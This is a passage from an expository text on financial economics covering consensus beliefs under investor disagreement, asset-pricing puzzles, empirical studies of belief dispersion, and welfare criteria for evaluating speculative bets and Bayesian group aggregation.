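| | Consensus probability of H | Price of the whole endowment | Expected return, by the consensus | Expected return, by the observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
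| Original beliefs | 2/3 | 1.50 | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| Beliefs swapped | 3/5 | 1.43 | 12.0% | 13.8% |

The average opinion is the same in both rows. In the first row, the richer investor, B, is the optimist, so the observer thinks the endowment is overpriced relative to its risk. In the second, B is the pessimist, so the observer sees a surprisingly high return.

### The two puzzles

Between 1889 and 1978, American stocks returned about 6 percentage points a year more than short-term government debt. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott pointed out in 1985 that this was far more than the standard model could explain, a problem known as the equity premium puzzle. In 1989 Philippe Weil described the riskless rate puzzle, which is that the real return on the safe asset, just under 1 per cent, was much lower than the model predicts.

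Mehra and Prescott's figures for consumption are growth of 1.8 per cent a year and volatility of 3.6 per cent. Suppose that stocks have a volatility of 16 per cent and that impatience adds 1 per cent a year to the riskless rate. The formulas then give:

| Representative agent | Excess return on stocks | Riskless rate |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, correct belief | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| γ = 10, correct belief | 5.8% | 11.9% |
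| γ = 2, correct belief, no disagreement | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| γ = 2, correct belief, variance of beliefs 0.04 | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| γ = 1, consensus growth of 0.6% | 5.8% | 1.5% |

Raising risk aversion to 10 gives roughly the right risk premium, but it makes the riskless rate far too high because people who expect to be richer are then very reluctant to save. Disagreement around a correct consensus leaves the premium unchanged and raises the riskless rate further. Pessimism improves both. Jouini and Napp accordingly found versions of their 2007 model with higher risk premiums and lower riskless rates than the standard model.

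In the last row, the consensus has to underestimate growth by only 1.2 points, but even an error of that size would be hard to sustain. After a century, average growth would be more than three standard deviations above what the consensus expected. The wealth of an investor with this belief, relative to that of an investor with the correct belief, would also typically halve every 13 years. And the calculation takes the 16 per cent volatility of stocks as given, whereas in the logarithmic model a claim on the whole endowment is only as volatile as consumption.

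Jouini and Napp (2010) examine the effects of disagreement when investors' errors average to zero. Their model has two logarithmic investors who start with equal wealth. One overestimates growth by as much as the other underestimates it, for example with forecasts of 3.6 per cent and zero. At equal wealth the errors cancel, and the excess return is the textbook 0.6 per cent. After a run of bad news, the pessimist might own three quarters of the wealth, which would raise the excess return to 4.6 per cent and lower the riskless rate from 2.7 to 1.8 per cent. After equally good news, the optimist would own three quarters of the wealth and the excess return would be −3.4 per cent.

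The reward for risk is therefore high in recessions and low in booms, as it seems to be in practice, but its average over all states is the standard one. But as a bond's maturity increases, its yield approaches the yield that the pessimist alone would set, which is 0.9 per cent in this example. Long-term bonds are valuable as insurance against very bad outcomes, and the pessimist thinks these outcomes are more likely and owns most of the wealth if they happen.

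### Where consensus pessimism could come from

Calvet and colleagues assume that investors disagree but that the simple average of their beliefs is correct. They distinguish three reasons why an observer might still expect a higher market return than the consensus belief implies.

One possible source of the bias is pessimism among the investors with the most weight in the consensus. If the more risk-tolerant or richer investors tend to think bad states more likely, the consensus does too. With logarithmic utility this is the only possible source, and the bias disappears for every asset if beliefs are unrelated to wealth and risk tolerance. Reversing A's and B's beliefs changed the observer's expected return for this reason.

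Investors may also disagree more about good states than about bad ones, which Calvet and colleagues call "doubt". Hal Varian showed in 1985 that when the slope of risk tolerance is below 1, wider disagreement about a state makes a claim on it cheaper. The consensus then gives disputed states too little weight, so it looks pessimistic if those are the good states.

For example, let the endowment be 1 in L, 2 in M and 3 in H. Two investors have γ = 2 and equal weights a_i, and on average they give the states probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If they agree, an observer who uses the average belief expects the market to return 38.1 per cent more than the riskless asset. If they agree about L but put the probability of H at 0.1 and 0.4, the figure rises to 39.5 per cent. If they instead agree about H but put the probability of L at 0.1 and 0.4, it falls to 35.7 per cent. All three figures are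 large because the endowment varies so much. Varian's result does not imply that disagreement raises the return on the market as a whole, because the effect depends on what investors disagree about.

The last channel is the adjustment coefficient r°, by which Calvet and colleagues rescale the endowment. When r° exceeds 1, the representative agent is richer in every state, and most people are more willing to bear a given risk when they are richer. But rescaling also widens the differences in endowment between states. These effects cancel if relative risk aversion is constant. If relative risk aversion falls as consumption rises, the agent requires a smaller premium, and an observer who ignores the rescaling will overestimate the agent's risk aversion. If it rises, as it does under constant absolute risk aversion, the observer will underestimate it.

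The group's relative risk aversion can fall as the total grows, even if each member's is constant, because less risk-averse investors own a larger share when the total is larger. When the logarithmic investor and the investor with γ = 2 shared totals of 3/4, 2 and 6, the group's relative risk aversion was 1.50, 1.33 and 1.20. Calvet and colleagues regard this effect as especially important because it doesn't require beliefs to follow any pattern across investors. But it seems far too weak to matter for the puzzle. With that pair of investors, a total of 2, an r° of 1.05 and the volatilities in the earlier table, it adds about 0.004 percentage points a year to the premium. Calvet and colleagues also concede that r° is not an independent cause, because the same equations determine both r° and the consensus belief.

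### A survey about coin tosses

Pessimism among risk-tolerant investors is the most promising of the three explanations, and researchers can test it by asking people about their beliefs. Jouini, Ben Mansour and colleagues (2008), in *Are Risk Averse Agents More Optimistic?*, interviewed 1,536 adults aged 22 to 55 face to face. Interviewers described a hypothetical game in which a coin is tossed ten times and each head pays €10, then asked how many heads the person expected and how much they would pay to play.

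The average person expected only 3.93 heads and would pay €11.96. Ben Mansour, Jouini and Napp (2006), in *Is there a pessimistic bias in individual beliefs?*, had already reported this tendency towards pessimism. The later article uses both answers to estimate each person's probability of heads and risk tolerance:

| Probability of heads | |
|---|---|
| True value | 0.50 |
| Simple average of beliefs | about 0.37 |
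| Average weighted by risk tolerance | about 0.30 |

Most of the gap between 0.50 and 0.30 comes from ordinary pessimism. Only about a third comes from the link between pessimism and risk tolerance that would make the consensus more pessimistic than the average investor.

Part of the link may come from the method. Jouini and colleagues used the questionnaire's separate questions about risk aversion only to check that people's answers were consistent. They inferred risk tolerance from how close the price each person would pay was to their expected winnings. If two people would both pay €10, but one expects three heads and the other expects seven, their estimated absolute risk aversions are 0.35 and 1.2. If people answered the question about heads more or less at random, those who gave low numbers would look risk-tolerant and those who gave high numbers would look cautious. The statistical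 model allows for random error in both answers, but only of a particular kind.

The weighted average is also sensitive to a few people. Ninety-five of those interviewed would pay at least as much as they expected to win, which implies infinite or negative risk tolerance. Jouini and colleagues treat these answers as noise around a normal degree of caution, because they could neither weight such people literally nor drop them without greatly changing the result. The request for an estimate "according to your experience and your luck" may also have led people to describe their luck rather than the coin.

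The paper claims only that the two averages differ enough to show a link, not that 0.30 measures pessimism in general. The survey is still directly relevant to complete-market aggregation because it is an attempt to measure the weights in the consensus belief. The same measurements for people's beliefs about economic growth, together with their wealth, would be more useful. Jouini and Napp (2010), in *Are More Risk-Averse Agents More Optimistic?*, look for a theoretical reason for the link in a rational-expectations model.

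### Disagreement about individual stocks

Most empirical work uses the spread of professional analysts' forecasts of company earnings as a measure of investors' disagreement. In the best-known study, from 2002, Karl Diether, Christopher Malloy and Anna Scherbina sorted American stocks by this spread, using data from 1983 to 2000. The 20% of stocks with the most disagreement earned about 9.5 percentage points a year less than the 20% with the least. *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Beliefs and Asset Pricing Theory* notes that the effect was strongest among small stocks and stocks that had done badly over the previous year, and that it contradicts the view that disagreement is a sign of risk.

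The usual explanation, which Edward Miller proposed in 1977, relies on limits to short selling. Suppose that investors' valuations of a stock are spread evenly between 90 and 110 dollars, that the true value is 100, and that the most optimistic quarter of investors can hold all the shares. If the others cannot sell short, the price is 105. If opinions spread out to between 80 and 120, the price rises to 110, and later returns are worse. Pessimists' opinions are missing from the price because they can do no more than stay out of the market. In a complete market they would sell, and the consensus would include them. (Miller's investors overpay even if they never expect to resell, unlike those of Harrison and Kreps.)

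Later studies disagree about how general the finding is. Beddock (2021), in *Disagreeing forever*, summarizes several of them:

| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| Anderson, Ghysels and Juergens (2005) | More disagreement goes with higher returns |
| Doukas and co-authors (2006) | The 2002 result turns positive after controlling for uncertainty in analysts' forecasts |
| Avramov and co-authors (2009) | The negative effect comes from firms without investment-grade credit ratings, and almost vanishes elsewhere |
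| Buraschi and co-authors (2014) | The relation is positive for highly indebted firms and can be negative for moderately indebted ones |

The study by Evan Anderson, Eric Ghysels and Jennifer Juergens covers only seven years of monthly data, so it is weak evidence about average returns, which vary a great deal over such a short period. The finding by Doron Avramov and co-authors matters more here, because firms without investment-grade ratings make up less than 5 per cent of the market's total value. Limits on short selling could easily explain mispricing in such a small part of the market, and we can infer little from it about the belief of an agent who owns the whole market.

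### Both signs without a ban on short sales

A market without limits on short sales can also produce low returns when disagreement is high. Atmaz and Basak (2015), in *Belief Dispersion in the Stock Market*, the working version of their 2018 article, study a stock that pays off at a single date T. Investors have every possible opinion about the growth of the expected payoff. Their opinions follow a bell curve, and all investors have the same γ. The representative agent's error about growth is m, and v is the standard deviation of opinions around it. The stock's true expected return, with the riskless rate set to zero, is

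γσ²k² − mk, where k = 1 + v²(T − t)/(γσ²).

Without disagreement or bias, k is 1 and the return is γσ². More disagreement raises k. This increases the first term, because wealth will shift between optimists and pessimists and make the stock riskier. But k also multiplies the agent's error, so when the consensus is optimistic and the stock is already too expensive, more disagreement makes it even more overpriced.

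Disagreement also increases m after good news, because optimists gain from the news and gain more when opinions are further apart. Suppose γ = 2, the payoff's volatility is 10 per cent a year, ten years remain, v is 2 percentage points, and investors were right on average at the start. For the same news, more disagreement then lowers the expected return if the consensus overestimates growth by more than about 0.7 percentage points a year, and raises it below that level.

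Atmaz and Basak argue that this reconciles the studies. They point out that the analysts in Diether and co-authors' study were too optimistic overall, and that the negative effect was stronger for stocks that people were more optimistic about. Jialin Yu similarly found in 2011 that the effect was stronger for growth stocks, whose prices are high relative to the company's book value. But Miller's theory can also explain why stocks with optimistic buyers do badly, so we can't tell from this evidence which mechanism is at work. Atmaz and Basak's model also has only one stock. Explaining why some stocks do worse than others would require a model with several stocks and separate disagreements about each.

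For this reason, Beddock tests a related model on the market as a whole. In the model, each generation of investors passes its beliefs to the next, so disagreement persists, and more disagreement always means a higher expected return. Beddock uses analysts' forecasts of long-term earnings growth from January 1982 to December 2019 to measure disagreement, then averages it across companies. The test compares this average with returns on an index of the same companies over periods from one month to two years. In most versions of the test, higher disagreement preceded higher returns. The coefficients for volatility were also mostly positive, but they were not statistically significant and their sign changed over time.

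This is a better test of the complete-market theory than comparisons between stocks, because short-sale limits matter less for a broad index. But Beddock describes the evidence as only suggestive, and the 38-year sample contains just 19 separate two-year periods. Analysts' average disagreement about individual companies may also be a poor measure of what investors think about the whole economy.

### How strongly people act on their beliefs

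Surveying investors directly avoids using analysts as stand-ins for them. Stefano Giglio and co-authors repeatedly surveyed clients of the fund manager Vanguard and matched their answers to their portfolios. Beddock cites the survey as evidence that investors' beliefs differ widely and persistently, and that investors seem willing to agree to disagree, as the theory of consensus beliefs assumes.

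The portfolios fit the theory less well. In results published in 2021, an investor who expected stocks to return one percentage point more over the next year held only about 0.7 percentage points more of the portfolio in stocks. If stocks have a volatility of 16 per cent, the difference should be 39 points for a logarithmic investor and 4 points even for an investor with γ = 10.

Like the Kelly bettors who staked only a fifth of the full amount, these investors act as if they had moved their opinions most of the way towards the consensus. If they all do this to the same degree, the consensus doesn't change, and the wealth-weighted average of their original opinions still sets the price. But wealth moves between optimists and pessimists much more slowly, which weakens the swings in Jouini and Napp's model. If some investors act on their opinions more readily than others, an economist who weights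 survey answers by wealth will get the wrong consensus.

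## Why the representative agent is a poor guide to welfare and policy

With logarithmic utility, the consensus belief depends on how wealth is distributed, so a government can change it by redistributing wealth. Suppose A and B are logarithmic investors and, before they trade, a government transfers half of B's claim on H to A. The total is still 1 in both states, and neither investor has changed their opinion. But A's share of wealth rises from 1/3 to 5/7, and the consensus probability of H falls from 0.667 to 0.571, which is closer to A's opinion.

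The price of a claim on H falls from 2 claims on L to 4/3. An economist who had fitted a representative agent to the original prices would predict no change, because the agent's endowment, utility and belief are the same as before. What A receives was worth one claim on L at the old prices but is worth only 2/3 of one at the new prices. B expected to lose half of their wealth but loses two thirds.

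The transfer also changes how the agent judges other policies. Suppose a project would raise total consumption by 20 per cent in L and lower it by 10 per cent in H, with everyone keeping the same fraction of each state's total. A logarithmic agent favors the project if H has a probability below 0.634. The agent fitted to the original economy therefore rejects it, and the agent fitted after the transfer accepts it. A favors the project and B opposes it in both cases, so the agent's verdict changes only because wealth has moved between them.

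The economist could avoid these errors by recomputing the consensus belief after the transfer. But that requires knowing what A and B each believe, and the representative agent was supposed to make this unnecessary.

### Kirman's critique and the pricing defence

Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, made this complaint more generally about macroeconomics. If a policy affects people differently, the agent who represented them before the change may not represent them afterwards. One of Kirman's examples is a 1991 study by Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe of margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. These limits change the behavior of only some investors, and Kupiec and Sharpe showed that calculating the effect on the original representative agent would give misleading conclusions about share price volatility.

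Kirman also sees no general reason for a group of maximizers to act like one maximizer. Hugo Sonnenschein and Gérard Debreu had shown in the 1970s that when individuals maximize, their total demand is continuous, satisfies the overall budget constraint, and depends only on relative prices, but can otherwise take almost any form. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch found that this remains true even if everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income. Logarithmic investors like A and B avoid this problem because their equilibrium is unique. More recently, Jackson and Yariv found in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that a representative agent can have the same structure of preferences as the population only if individual utility is linear in the allocation, a condition that logarithmic utility does not meet.

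Kirman also objects that when data contradict a representative-agent model, researchers cannot tell from the test whether the theory of behavior is wrong or whether it is impossible to describe everybody as one person.

The usual defence of these models is that economists never intended them for questions about distribution or coordination. Kirman calls this defence untenable, but it is more persuasive for asset pricing than for macroeconomics. In a complete market, an agent fitted to today's prices will correctly price any new combination of existing claims. In the logarithmic market, the agent also correctly predicts what happens when the totals change and everyone's ownership fractions stay the same. However, a tax, a bailout or a boom in one industry usually changes those fractions, so many questions that seem to be only about prices also involve redistribution.

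The most important objection for welfare comes from a 1984 example by Michael Jerison. Two consumers have fixed shares of total income, and their combined choices are exactly those of a single representative consumer. Yet the representative prefers one situation to another when both consumers have the opposite preference, so an economist who recommended the representative's choice would make both consumers worse off in their own judgment.

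This can't happen to A and B if a policy changes only the totals and leaves their ownership fractions fixed, because the representative's ranking of totals is then a weighted sum of theirs. It can happen if the policy affects how they trade.

### Trade that the agent never sees

The representative agent owns everything and has nobody to trade with. If the government closed the market, the total would still be 1 in both states, so the agent would be as well off as before. But A would have nothing to consume in H, and B would have nothing in L.

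The representative agent also leaves out the reasons for trade. At the equilibrium prices, A and B could insure each other fully, with A getting 1/3 and B getting 2/3 in both states. Because they disagree about the odds, they also make a side bet, which leaves A with 1/2 in L and 1/4 in H.

Suppose full insurance is free for A and B, but their bet would use up one per cent of total consumption in each state. Both would still rather bet. The representative agent prefers full insurance because it cares only about total consumption. As in Jerison's example, the agent's preference is the opposite of everyone else's, but here it is less obvious that the agent is wrong.

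### What A and B expect to gain

Negishi's planner values the logarithmic economy at the representative agent's expected utility plus a leftover term, K, that does not depend on the totals. K has no effect on prices, but it contains the gains that A and B expect from betting. Substituting each investor's share of consumption into it gives

K = Σ_i w_i ln w_i + Σ_i w_i D_i, where D_i = Σ_s p_i(s) ln[p_i(s)/π(s)].

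The first sum is what the planner would get by giving each investor the fraction w_i of a total of 1 in every state, which is full insurance. D_i is the relative entropy of the consensus from investor i's belief. It has the same form as the measure that determines which investors survive in the long run, but with i's own belief in place of the truth. It equals the expected utility that i thinks the bet adds.

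D is 0.059 for A and 0.016 for B. A therefore values the bet as much as a guaranteed 6.1 per cent increase in consumption, and B as much as a guaranteed 1.7 per cent increase. The wealth-weighted average of D is 0.031.

A and B cannot both be right. This table shows the effect of moving from full insurance to the equilibrium, measured in expected utility:

| Belief used to judge the change | A's gain | B's gain | Weighted sum |
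|---|---|---|---|
| Each investor's own | 0.059 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| A's, for both (H has probability 1/2) | 0.059 | −0.085 | −0.037 |
| The consensus, for both (2/3) | −0.057 | −0.017 | −0.030 |
| B's, for both (3/4) | −0.114 | 0.016 | −0.027 |

If either A or B is right, that investor gains less than the other loses. If the consensus is right, the bet is fair and both are worse off, because they have taken on risk with no expected gain.

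The weighted sum is negative for any shared belief because it is negative in both states. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, the best way to divide one unit is to give A 1/3 and B 2/3, so any other division is worse whichever state occurs. The shortfall is 0.057 in L and 0.017 in H.

### Whether the gains should count

By the Pareto criterion, a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, with each person judging by their own beliefs and tastes. A bet that both sides want to make passes this test. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) uses two mathematically identical examples to show why this is troubling. In one, Alice likes apples, Bob likes bananas, and they swap fruit. In the other, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks there is a one-third chance, and they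 bet a dollar on it. Alice can't be mistaken about liking apples, but Ann and Bill have incompatible beliefs about the same event.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) calls such agreement spurious because people reach the same preference for conflicting reasons. Mongin imagines a poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to a rich neighbor, some because they expect it to end the country's old way of life and others because they are sure it won't. Mongin argues that an outside organization should give this unanimity no weight, since only the citizens' reasons could justify the bridge, and those reasons conflict.

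A and B's bet fits this pattern. A wants it because A thinks L is more likely than the prices imply, and B wants it because B thinks L is less likely. Mongin's argument removes one reason for approving the bet, but it doesn't give a reason to forbid it.

Mongin considers a narrower rule under which unanimity counts only when people agree about both the relevant probabilities and the relevant utilities. This seems too strict for A and B, because they disagree about the odds. Under this rule, their agreement would not count in favor of even the insurance that keeps each of them from having nothing in one state.

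Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, are willing to call a bet bad. Their main example is a wager between the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson about whether a pillow had a natural filling. In the paper's account, Stiglitz put the probability at 0.9 and Wilson at 0.1. They had to cut the pillow open to find out. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 to replace the pillow. Each expected to gain $35, but together they were certain to lose $50.

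Their criterion requires the same verdict to hold under every reasonable belief, which they define as every weighted average of the individuals' beliefs. For A and B, this covers all probabilities of H from 1/2 to 3/4. One version of the criterion adds up expected utilities with fixed weights. If the weights are the wealth shares, the last three rows of the table show that the equilibrium is worse than full insurance throughout this range. Equal weights give the same result, though a planner who cared almost entirely about A could disagree.

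The other version needs no weights. Under it, an allocation is inefficient if, for every reasonable belief, some alternative would make both people better off by that belief. The equilibrium is inefficient because, whatever the belief, both investors would be better off if each received the average of their risky consumption under that belief for certain. If H has a probability of 2/3, these averages are 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. If it has a probability of 1/2, they are 3/8 and 5/8. Full insurance is efficient under every belief in the range. By the ordinary Pareto criterion, the equilibrium is efficient and full insurance is not.

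The criterion gives no answer in some cases. If Wilson had thought the pillow was probably poisonous, the bet that destroyed it would do good according to his belief and harm according to Stiglitz's. Brunnermeier and colleagues mostly attribute disagreement to mistakes in processing information, such as overconfidence, and set aside people who simply start with different priors. The theory of consensus beliefs generally assumes that investors do start with different priors, so a planner may be less sure that A or B has a distorted belief.

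Gilboa and colleagues propose a no-betting criterion that does not require anyone to be irrational. Under it, a change is an improvement if everyone affected prefers it and would still prefer it if they all shared some single belief. In their example, Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90 per cent chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, an investor who puts the chance at 30 per cent, supplies the money in return for half the profit. Both would still want the deal if they shared Agnes's belief. No shared belief would make both Ann and Bill prefer their change, so it is not an improvement under this criterion.

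The criteria give these verdicts for A and B. Full insurance means consumption of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, and the last column uses those shares as weights:

| Change | Ordinary Pareto | No-betting Pareto | Belief-neutral welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endowments to full insurance | Improvement | Improvement | Better |
| Endowments to equilibrium | Improvement | Improvement | Better |
| Full insurance to equilibrium | Improvement | Not an improvement | Worse |
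| Equilibrium to full insurance | Not an improvement | Not an improvement | Better |

Having a market is better than not having one under all three criteria, because ruin in one state is worse than any bet that A and B make. Undoing the bet once they have made it is an improvement only under the belief-neutral criterion. Neither allocation is an improvement on the other under the no-betting criterion, because A and B both object to giving up the bet and no shared belief could justify placing it.

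The second and third rows also show that the no-betting criterion depends on how people divide their trades into steps. If A and B insure each other fully and then bet, the bet fails the criterion, but if they go straight from their endowments to the same final allocation, the whole trade passes because the insurance is valuable enough to make up for the bet. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on the starting point and on the order in which people propose trades.

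They also allow the justifying belief to lie outside the range of the individuals' beliefs, on the grounds that if some people are wrong, everyone might be. A regulator then need not know what anybody believes, and could ask the parties to a large trade to name one belief under which they would all gain. But if the parties can add a state in which the trade makes everyone rich, a belief that makes this state likely enough will justify almost any trade, even if they all consider the state impossible.

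### Defending the ordinary criterion

One defence is that probabilities, like utilities in Savage's theory, only help describe what a person prefers. On this view, there is no more reason to discount Ann's bet than Alice's apple. Gilboa and colleagues accept that the view is coherent, but point out that people ask experts for probabilities and criticize each other's beliefs as unreasonable, which they don't do with tastes. The view is also hard to maintain if A and B bet repeatedly, because their beliefs then help determine who ends up with the wealth.

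Another defence extends consumer sovereignty to beliefs. If A and B know that they disagree and still want to bet, perhaps nobody else should interfere. This seems a good argument for letting them bet, but it doesn't follow that an economist should count 0.059 and 0.016 as benefits. The argument is also much weaker when someone bets with other people's money. Gilboa and colleagues can imagine making it for individuals but not for a pension fund.

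People may also enjoy betting, and Brunnermeier and colleagues admit that Stiglitz and Wilson might have. The hope of winning bets also gives traders a reason to gather information, which can make markets more useful for sharing risk. One can count these benefits without also counting both sides' expected winnings.

More recent work looks at people who are unsure of their own probabilities. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that requiring a single justifying probability may be too restrictive for such people. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) studies a planner who worries that everyone's model of the world is distorted. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) find that unanimity can be spurious even when people share a set of probabilities.

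### Aggregating beliefs and tastes together

A planner generally cannot avoid these disputes by combining everyone's beliefs into one belief and everyone's utilities into one utility, and then maximizing expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved this in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*. They required that the group's belief depend only on individual beliefs, that its values depend only on individual values, that it adopt any belief its members share, and that its decisions always be Pareto optimal. All four requirements can be met only if the group's belief is the belief of one member, whatever the others think.

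Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result without assuming that the planner combines beliefs and values separately. The premises are roughly these:

1. Each person maximizes expected utility, using their own probabilities and a utility function that is the same in every state.
2. The planner does too, with one belief and one utility function.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the planner.
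4. People differ sufficiently in both their beliefs and their tastes.

To see why these conflict, suppose a planner has to rank every way of dividing consumption between A and B in L and H. By the third premise, the planner's expected utility must be a weighted sum of A's and B's. B then counts three times as much relative to A in H as in L, as with Negishi's planner.

The second premise requires the planner's tastes to be the same in both states. Since A and B each want more for themselves, this is possible only if one of them has a weight of zero. The planner then simply adopts the other's belief and utility. A stronger Pareto condition rules this out by requiring the planner to side with A whenever A has a preference and B is indifferent, and vice versa. No planner can then satisfy all the premises.

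A planner who averages both beliefs and utilities must give up the third premise. With the consensus belief and weights of 1/3 and 2/3, this planner prefers full insurance to the equilibrium by 0.030, even though A and B both prefer the equilibrium. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler showed in 2004 that such averaging follows from a weaker Pareto condition, which applies only to choices where people agree on the relevant probabilities. Mongin notes that most writers would rather give up the Pareto principle than the planner's rationality, and offers spurious unanimity as a separate reason to give up the principle.

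Mongin also questions whether a planner should always accept a probability that everyone agrees on. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then says there is a 10 per cent chance that the number of white balls drawn was even. A planner who averages their beliefs also gets 10 per cent. But each would say this only after drawing a white ball, so the number must have been two, which is even. The example depends on private information, whereas A and B disagree because they started with different priors.

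### How the logarithmic market avoids the conflict

The representative agent of a logarithmic market has one belief and one utility function, and no investor is a dictator. This does not contradict the theorems, because the agent ranks only total consumption, not ways of dividing it between A and B. The ranking assumes that the market will divide each total efficiently.

If ownership fractions are fixed, each investor receives a fixed fraction of the total in each state, so each investor's utility is the logarithm of the total plus a constant. A and B therefore have the same utility function when they compare totals, and differ only in their beliefs. Mongin's fourth premise fails, and the planner can average their beliefs without conflict.

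The conflict returns if we ask Negishi's planner to rank divisions as well. This planner respects all of A's and B's shared preferences, including their wish to bet, but has different tastes in different states. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* shows that the impossibility disappears if utility may vary freely between states. But the planner's choices then no longer determine a belief.

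The weights also come from the equilibrium, so the market's consensus belief depends on who owns what. This violates Hylland and Zeckhauser's requirement that a group's belief depend only on its members' beliefs.
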